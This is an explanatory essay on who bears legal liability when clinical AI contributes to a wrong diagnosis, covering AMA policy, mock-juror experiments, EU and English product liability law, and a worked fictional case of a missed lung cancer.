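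The AMA used a similar principle in its 13 October 2026 framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. A hospital that sets an alert's threshold would answer for it, even though another company built the model.

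Dividing responsibility can leave the patient with nobody to talk to. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) lists developers, data providers, the hospital's IT and care teams, and the clinician among those who affect a system's output, and each can blame the others. A hospital can avoid this by naming in advance one person who will investigate and explain errors.

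Sometimes a diagnostic program misses a cancer even though everybody did their job well. Then nobody deserves blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a properly tested drug has a rare side effect. The injured patient can still be compensated, because a country can choose to pay without finding fault, as New Zealand does for many injuries from medical treatment.

In countries that require proof of fault, it is more likely that nobody will be held liable in practice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, points out that opaque software makes it hard to determine what caused an error. Even if somebody was careless, the patient's lawyers may be unable to show that the carelessness caused the error.

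### The clinician as liability sink

A liability sink is a person who bears the legal blame for a system's failure despite having little control over the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a similar role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Clinicians are obvious candidates for blame because patients know their names and their signatures are in the record. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) quotes Johns Hopkins University researchers who think responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than software vendors, health systems or regulators.

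Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, made the same complaint in a 2026 report. According to *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), the organisation says that clinicians could face a negligence claim if they reject good advice from an automated system, and could become the "liability sink", the party held liable for the system's error, if they follow bad advice that they had little means of checking.

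Doctors usually do not pay the damages for a wrong diagnosis themselves. In England, the National Health Service normally pays for errors by its hospital staff, and most American doctors have insurance. But a claim can take years, a licensing body may investigate, and in the United States malpractice payments go on a national record that hospitals check before they hire a doctor.

Medical Protection also has an interest in describing its members as victims. A radiologist with plenty of time and a clear view of the scan has real control over the diagnosis, so using software does not make her a liability sink. A nurse who must start treatment whenever an alert appears is much closer to one. Radiologists disagree about who should bear the risk. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 percent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from an AI system and 41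 percent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

### Four combinations of advice and response

Most claims over a wrong diagnosis are for negligence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) states that patients in both the United States and Germany have to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused their injury. English law requires the same proof.

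| | Clinician follows the machine | Clinician rejects the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | The patient gets the right diagnosis and normally has no claim | The patient can argue that the clinician ignored a warning |
| Machine wrong | The patient can argue that the clinician should have noticed the error, and may also have a claim against the hospital or developer | The patient gets the right diagnosis and normally has no claim |

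When a clinician rejects a machine's correct advice, courts consider what a careful clinician would have done with the information available at the time. Later evidence that the machine was right does not prove negligence. In England, doctors are generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did and that opinion has a logical basis. A radiologist has a reasonable defence if they looked again at an area the machine flagged, saw what looked like an old scar and recorded this, but a poor one if they closed the warning without looking.

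A clinician who follows a program's wrong advice faces the same test. The clinician's defence is stronger if the hospital had checked the program, the patient was the kind it was designed for, and nothing in the history or examination contradicted the result. Automation bias may explain why the clinician overlooked a contradiction, but a court need not accept it as an excuse.

The legal risk also depends on whether the advice is unusual. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen suggested that American law favours standard care. If a program recommends an unusual dose and the doctor gives the usual one, the doctor has a good defence even if the program was right. If the doctor gives the unusual dose and it harms the patient, the defence is weaker. Doctors would then have a legal reason to ignore software when it recommends something new.

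### What mock jurors decided

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In the best-known experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented cases (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, which led to permanent damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died.

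The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. For the brain bleed, the results included:

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | just over 56 percent |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50 percent |
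| AI also missed it, with the share of its negative results that are wrong | about 33 percent |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9 percent |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent of participants sided with the patient when AI had found the cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version but lost far more often when AI had been right. In the bleed case, the radiologist won slightly more often when AI had also missed the bleed than when AI was not mentioned, though the 6-percentage-point difference could be due to chance.

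Bernstein calls the higher rate an "AI penalty" and thinks people expect AI to be perfect. But some penalty is reasonable. A correct flag shows that the bleed was detectable and gives the radiologist a reason to look again. That reason is weaker if the flags are often false, and Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the error rate.

Error rates matter because a court sees only the dismissals that went wrong. Suppose software flags 1,000 scans for a possible bleed, and 100 of them show one. A radiologist rightly dismisses 880 of the 900 scans without a bleed and wrongly dismisses 5 of the 100 with one. More than 99 percent of the dismissals are correct, but only the five wrong ones can lead to a lawsuit, and in each case the jury will hear that the software was right.

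Bernstein worries that doctors will respond with defensive medicine, ordering tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. In this example, a radiologist who ordered a follow-up for every flag would find five more bleeds but order 880 more unnecessary follow-ups, or 176 for each additional bleed. That may be worthwhile when the scan is quick and the condition is deadly, but hospitals should decide by comparing the harms to patients rather than by guessing what a jury would think.

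A second experiment tested whether a different routine would protect the radiologist. In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people a similar case. About 75 percent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the images once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read them twice. If the two groups were the same size, the difference is plausibly between about 11 and 33 percentage points.

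The second reading did not change the diagnosis, so participants apparently gave credit for the extra effort. But Bettelheim asks whether radiologists have time to read twice. If most hospitals adopted the practice, a radiologist who read only once might look more careless than before. AJMC (2026) adds that the study does not show whether reading twice would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

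Mock juries cannot show how often doctors will lose real cases. Most malpractice claims are settled, dropped or dismissed before a jury hears them. Real jurors also discuss the case and hear witnesses, including experts for the doctor, who could explain how often the software gives false alarms. The versions of the experiment that gave jurors error rates may therefore be closer to a real trial than the versions with the most striking results.

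In the experiments, as in real trials, everyone already knows where the abnormality was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once somebody has pointed it out and they can see it for themselves. An AI mark on the same spot probably strengthens this hindsight bias.

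### Juries, court experts and unusual advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the prediction that jurors would punish doctors who follow unusual advice. In the study, 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a case in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed.

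Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide the case. Their version concerned which dose of chemotherapy to give a patient with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

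| Physician's decision | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article gives the German physicians' average for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

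All three groups judged the physician who rejected standard advice from the AI most harshly. Because this physician had gone against both the AI and ordinary practice, the low rating doesn't show how much each departure contributed. When the advice was nonstandard, it made little difference whether the physician accepted or rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI, contrary to what Price and colleagues feared.

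That conclusion is best supported for the American public, for whom the plausible range for the difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice ran from 0.10 points in favour of rejecting to 0.36 in favour of accepting. For the German physicians, the range extended to 0.67 points in favour of accepting, which is nearly as large as the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice. Their sample was therefore too small to show that they treated the two decisions alike.

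Every average was also above the middle of the scale, so participants on the whole considered even the least popular decision reasonable. A difference of 0.7 points might change few verdicts. The study concerned one choice of treatment, and the physicians came from four academic hospitals and may differ from the experts German courts appoint. Jurors may also judge diagnoses differently, because they can think the right answer was obvious when they see a tumour on a scan, whereas few have an opinion about a chemotherapy dose.

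### Whether assigning responsibility changes diagnoses

Liability rules might improve care if they made doctors more careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested a version of this idea on 96 Chinese physicians, 24 in each of four groups. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination. They answered each case alone, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

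Three of the groups first read a statement about how the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility, and prompts repeated it during the cases. One statement gave the physician full responsibility, and another divided it equally. In the "dynamic" group, reminders of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement or prompts about responsibility.

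| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2 percent | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6 percent | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6 percent | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7 percent | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy, but it could have had a real effect in either direction, since the plausible range runs from 9 percentage points worse to 10 better. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but the drop could be due to chance. The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group, with a plausible range of 4.3 to 20.7.

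Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility may leave some of the thinking to the other party, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility, but they did not measure whether this happened. Physicians in both the equal and the dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control group, yet the equal group had the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group the highest. If diffusion explains the difference, physicians in the equal group accepted the AI's advice without checking it, while reminders led those in the dynamic group to check.

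A simpler explanation for the dynamic group's success is that a prompt at the moment of disagreement makes people look again, whether or not it mentions responsibility. A fifth group shown only "please check this case again" would have tested that. The confidence figures also call for caution, because the 0.04 gap probably compares each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy. A small gap is much easier to achieve that way than if Liu and Wu had calculated it case by case. Physicians who were wrong 28 percent of the time could then have reached 0.04 only by having almost no confidence in nearly all their wrong answers.

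No physician in the trial could be sued, so the trial shows the effect of statements and prompts, not of law. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that holding clinicians solely responsible helps them spot a machine's mistakes. A hospital could add a prompt that appears when a clinician and the machine disagree without waiting for legislation, though Liu and Wu warn that staff might start to ignore it.

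### What doctors, hospitals and developers propose

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that sets separate duties for physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians cannot be expected to protect patients from AI when they do not control much of its development and use. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the framework also targets indemnification clauses. In these clauses, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses, so a hospital might agree to pay if a patient sues the vendor.

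The AMA's delegates adopted a stronger policy on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that it calls for laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or not to follow its recommendation. When a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable instead of the physician. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) adds that hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they required doctors to use the product, and that AI companies would have to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

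Together these protections cover much of the two cases in the four-case grid where patients usually have a claim. A law that protected every doctor who declined a recommendation would protect the radiologist who closed a warning without looking. A narrower law could protect only doctors who examined the evidence and recorded a reason. Hospitals also need doctors to do this so they can learn from overrides.

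Protecting doctors who follow wrong advice from a program could leave some patients without compensation, because an error is not necessarily a defect. A program accurately sold as having 90 percent sensitivity misses one in ten patients who have the disease, even when it works as designed. The vendor can then say that the product was sound, and the doctor can say that relying on it was reasonable. Compulsory insurance would help only patients who can prove a claim against the vendor.

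A speaker at a 2025 American Medical Association panel, quoted in Medical Economics, told physicians that they were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also wanted developers to disclose more about their products.

According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well the systems perform, because opaque software makes flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. Both positions have merit, but neither developers nor hospitals can monitor the systems alone. Developers know how the model works and see results from many hospitals, while each hospital knows which patients it treats, which scanners it uses and whether staff read the warnings. This local knowledge matters because performance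 can vary greatly between sites, as it did with the Epic sepsis models.

A rival proposal would make some AI companies health care providers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, which would let states license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI, in some cases without human supervision. The company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who relied on its service. To move beyond a provisional two-year licence, it would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

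The bill would make it clear whom a patient should sue when no doctor was involved. But if the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive its provisional licence on its own sworn statement, which would weaken the checks made before the service started. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

### Software as a product

Patients who sue a manufacturer may not need to prove carelessness. Under strict product liability, they have to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured them. Whether they can use this rule against the maker of diagnostic software depends partly on whether the law treats software as a product.

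According to Cognizant, companies that build AI into medical devices or apps count as manufacturers under the European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Because opaque software makes defects and their effects hard to prove, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

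The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules, although a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. Not every wrong output counts as a defect under the directive, and negligence claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on national law.

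England has no equivalent. Phillips reports Medical Protection's complaint that courts have not treated software as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. In a consultation draft, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, took the view that the Act would apply to AI built into a physical product but essentially not to standalone AI. On that view, a patient might have a strict liability claim if the software came inside a scanner, but not if the hospital had bought the same software separately. The Law Commission plans to review this area of law.

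The taskforce defends negligence as a flexible alternative, because a court can examine everyone in the supply chain and ask what each should have done. Phillips thinks a hospital's purchasing team surely owes some duty to assess and monitor a tool. But she points out that without decided cases, nobody knows what standard a court will apply. Guidance from professional bodies could help, since courts take it into account.

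In the United States, a contract may affect who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case that reached Alabama's supreme court, over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Patients do not sign such agreements, but the wording can be evidence of who had taken responsibility for diagnosing them. If other courts follow this approach, a developer could shift much of its risk to doctors with one sentence in a contract, without giving them any more control over the software. The ruling does not bind courts in other states, and Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do.

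### One missed cancer under different rules

In a fictional case, a 61-year-old man has a chest scan in early 2027. The hospital's software marks nothing, the radiologist reports the scan as clear, and 14 months later doctors find lung cancer that has spread. A small tumour is visible on the first scan. Shortly before that scan, the developer released a major update that made the software worse at finding small tumours on scans from older scanners. The developer told the hospital to retest the software, but the hospital did not.

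| Rules | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Negligent if a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour | May be liable for its staff and for not retesting | May rely on a licence that leaves decisions to doctors |
| England | Same test, but the NHS normally pays | Liable for its staff, and perhaps for not retesting | The patient probably has to prove negligence |
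| EU directive | National negligence law applies | National negligence law applies | Liable without proof of carelessness if the update made the software defective |
| AMA policy | Protected if the product was defective and used as intended | Responsible if it required staff to use the software | Liable for a defective product |

The Cicero bill would matter only if a licensed AI company had provided the reading as its own service. The company would then owe the patient the duties of a provider.

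The patient still has to prove that the error made a difference. In England he must show that earlier treatment would have given him a better than 50 percent chance of a cure. If the chance was 50 percent or less, he normally fails, even if the delay cost him a real chance of survival. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected a claim by a man whose chance of survival had fallen from 42 to 25 percent after a delayed diagnosis. Many American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

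A claim against the developer must also show that the update caused the miss. Suppose the software found 90 percent of such tumours before the update and 60 percent after it, and that the update only added misses. Of every 40 tumours that the new version misses, the old one would have found 30, so there is a 75 percent chance that the update caused this miss. Suppose also that the radiologist would have acted on a correct mark 90 percent of the time, and that earlier treatment had a 70 percent chance of success. Each step is more likely than not, which courts generally accept as proof. Yet the chance that all three are true is 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 47 percent.

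If an English court found both the hospital and the developer liable for £200,000, the patient could collect the whole sum from either. If the court held the hospital 60 percent responsible and the developer 40 percent, a hospital that had paid in full could claim £80,000 from the developer. But if the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer against such losses, it might have to bear that £80,000 too. If the developer was insolvent, the hospital would bear it even without such an agreement. The EU directive prevents a company from using a contract to avoid its liability to the patient, but a hospital and a developer can still agree which of them finally pays.

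All of these claims depend on records of what the software did. Cognizant notes that the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but this patient learned of his cancer after 14 months. A hospital that deleted the logs at six months might be unable to show which version of the software analysed his scan, or whether the radiologist opened the images before signing the report.
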